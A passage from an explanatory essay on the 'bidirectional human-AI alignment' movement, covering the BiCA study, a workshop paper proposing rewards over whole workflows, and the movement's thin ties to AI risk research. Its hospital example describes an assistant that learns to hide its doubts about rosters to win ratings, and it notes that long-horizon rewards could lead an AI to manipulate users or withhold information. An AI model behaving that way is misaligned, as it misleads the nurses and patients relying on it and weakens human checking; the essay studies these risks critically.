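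The "human" in the study was a program that garbled about 5% of its messages and sometimes updated its habits after hearing from the AI. Li and Song acknowledge that no people took part and call for tests with human subjects. Simulation also made the budget easy to enforce because the researchers could train the partner directly, whereas a hospital can't set a limit on how far a nurse's judgement drifts.

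The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting both ways, because the one-way system lacked an instructor that gave the partner hints, the learned code, and a component that translated between the two players' internal representations. Any of these might account for some of the gain.

Li and Song then tested 15 variants of BiCA, changing one feature at a time. None succeeded in more than about 16% of games, far below even the one-way system's 70.3%, and they don't explain why. They say each variant normally played 500 games, but the best reported rate, 15.63%, is impossible with 500 games and matches five wins in 32. Until someone explains these figures or repeats the experiment, BiCA is better evidence that researchers can turn the idea into a training method than that the method works.

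### What stood in the way in 2026

A separate workshop in September 2025 brought together 70 people from 43 institutions in eight countries, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) drew on the workshop's discussions to propose a different target for training.

The usual method trains a model to give answers that score well one at a time. Chen and colleagues would score the whole course of the work:

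E[ Σ r*(x_t, a_t^H, a_t^AI; τ_<t) ]

At each step t, x_t is the situation, a_t^H and a_t^AI are what the person and the AI do, and τ_<t is everything that has happened between them so far. (This τ is unrelated to BiCA's budget.) The reward r* depends on all four. The AI should choose its actions to maximize the expected total reward.

Suppose the hospital assistant can either hide its doubts about a roster or point them out. The nurse prefers that it hide them because that saves her time. But after a few weeks without problems, she stops checking the rosters, and a bad one gets through.

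| | Her rating each week | Total over ten weeks | Cost of the bad roster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its doubts | 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Points them out | 6 | 60 | 0, because she catches it | 60 |

Training on the whole ten weeks, rather than on weekly ratings, would teach the assistant to point out its doubts instead of hiding them. This is an advantage, but somebody has to notice the bad roster, work out what caused it and decide how much harm it did.

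The participants named three kinds of barrier:

- **Conceptual.** The most common complaint was that there isn't enough theory of how people and AI interact. What exists lies scattered across HCI, cognitive science and organisational psychology, and AI systems change faster than researchers can study them.
- **Translation.** Some problems appear only in real workplaces, but companies run many of the relevant systems and keep the data private. Theorists and people who work on applications also collaborate too little.
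- **Evaluation.** Researchers lack standard measures, good records of people working with AI, shared test environments and studies that last long enough to show change.

Research on human teams could supply some of the missing theory. Chen and colleagues report that people usually keep relying on a capable colleague who makes occasional mistakes, but withdraw quickly if they suspect deception. Teams tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect facts that only one member has. Good teams learn who knows what. On the ward, the nurse may know that two colleagues share childcare, while the assistant has information showing that sickness rises every February. Neither will ask for the other's information without knowing that it exists.

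These findings may not fully apply to AI. A human colleague has a reputation, a role and something to lose, which help others interpret a mistake. An AI system can be fluent and wrong without showing any of the usual signs. Chen and colleagues therefore think designers will have to deliberately build what human teams often develop by working together.

They also considered the objection that this belongs to HCI or workplace design, not alignment. They replied that a model's behaviour affects what people notice, when they check and what they delegate, so changing only the screen or the workflow may not be enough. The ten-week example supports them, because the assistant learned in training to hide its doubts.

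### Should people have to adapt to AI?

A charge nurse who had no say in her hospital's purchase of a scheduling assistant could hear "aligning humans to AI" as an instruction to get used to the software. Parts of the 2024 review encourage that reading, such as a category that includes efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash". Mike Cooley, whose colleagues at Lucas Aerospace proposed different products instead of adapting to the company's plans, would probably have asked whether the backlash was justified.

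Shen and colleagues answer that their framework puts people "in a position of agency". They want people to be able to recognise risky intentions in an AI system and stop it from acting on them. Their definition of "humans" includes people who never use AI but may feel its effects, such as the hospital's patients. The framework also covers audits, regulation and the choice to reject a system. Adjusting one's trust can mean trusting AI less.

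This is a good answer to the charge that they want obedience, but it is less helpful to someone without power. Changing "to AI" to "with AI" made the phrase friendlier, but the framework doesn't require anyone to act on what the nurse says or give her a vote on the contract, even if she understands the assistant perfectly and criticises it well.

The objection is also technical. Suppose the nurse wants at most four night shifts a month and the assistant gives her six. The gap closes if the assistant learns to give her four, or if she grows tired of complaining and comes to accept six. A researcher who measures only how well the nurse and the assistant agree would record the same success in both cases.

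Russell had faced this problem too. His early answer was to serve the preferences people started with, but that could hold them to views they had outgrown. Researchers studying mutual adaptation would at least need to record what people wanted at the start, then ask them whether they still approve of the change once they know how it happened.

Chen and colleagues recognise that an AI system rewarded for long-term results might influence users' beliefs or attention without their consent, or withhold information to get better performance later. They argue that this risk makes research on such systems more necessary. That is a fair reason to study the systems in controlled conditions, but it doesn't justify selling them to hospitals before anyone knows how to prevent these problems.

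### Did it reach AI risk research?

The movement has clearly connected HCI researchers with those who train and evaluate language models. Michael Terry, Savvas Petridis and Meredith Ringel Morris, who had already worked on interactive alignment at Google, helped write the review, as did specialists in machine learning and NLP. The movement's connection with AI risk research is much weaker.

None of the 24 was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk or loss of control. The review acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation and doesn't mention the philanthropies that pay for much AI risk research. Shen and colleagues list eleven organisers of the 2025 CHI session, most of whom came from HCI and NLP.

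The other events had a few links to AI risk. Dawn Song, a computer security expert at Berkeley and one of the ICLR workshop's 15 organisers, had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio and others on managing extreme AI risks. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who gave *Keynote 1* (2025), studies how to interpret what happens inside AI models, a subject that matters to many alignment researchers. Dan Bohus of Microsoft, who gave *Keynote 5* (2025), is known for research on how machines interact with people in physical spaces. Lama Ahmad, a member of OpenAI's safety staff who works on AI's risks and social impacts, was an organiser and keynote speaker at the 2026 CHI workshop.

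The choice of papers narrowed the connection further. The search terms included "alignment", "bias" and "fairness" but not "safety", "oversight" or "control". The team excluded studies in which people didn't interact with AI, which would rule out many experiments on agents that exploit flaws in their objectives. It also didn't search LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much AI risk research first appeared.

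The review also focuses on models' outputs and leaves out their internal representations. This is a serious limitation in a case like the late patient entries, where researchers might have to examine the assistant's internal workings to identify its goal.

The review discusses existential risk in one three-sentence paragraph. Its section on future research contributes more, recommending systems that people can easily interrupt and correct, training exercises and live dashboards for supervisors, and checks that compare a model's statements with its internal activity, like a lie detector. An AI risk researcher would welcome this agenda, but it depends heavily on the kind of work the review left out.

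That researcher would also question how the review describes alignment. Shen and colleagues write that significant efforts have been made to get systems to follow the goals they are given, whereas designers still struggle to specify those goals fully. But a system can follow instructions throughout training and still have learned a different goal, like the game-playing agent that went to the coin's old position.

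Shen and colleagues cite Wikipedia's article on AI alignment for their claim that earlier research treats alignment as static and one-way. The claim is fair to RLHF as most companies practised it, but only half true of Russell's assistance game, in which the person's preferences stay fixed while the person and the machine adapt to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published that model eight years before the review.

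The most direct link to Russell's work appeared outside the bidirectional alignment events. When Chen and colleagues warned that an AI system might withhold information, they cited a 2024 paper on assistance games in which the machine can interfere with what the person observes. Russell and Vincent Conitzer were among its authors, and Conitzer also co-wrote the 2026 workshop paper.
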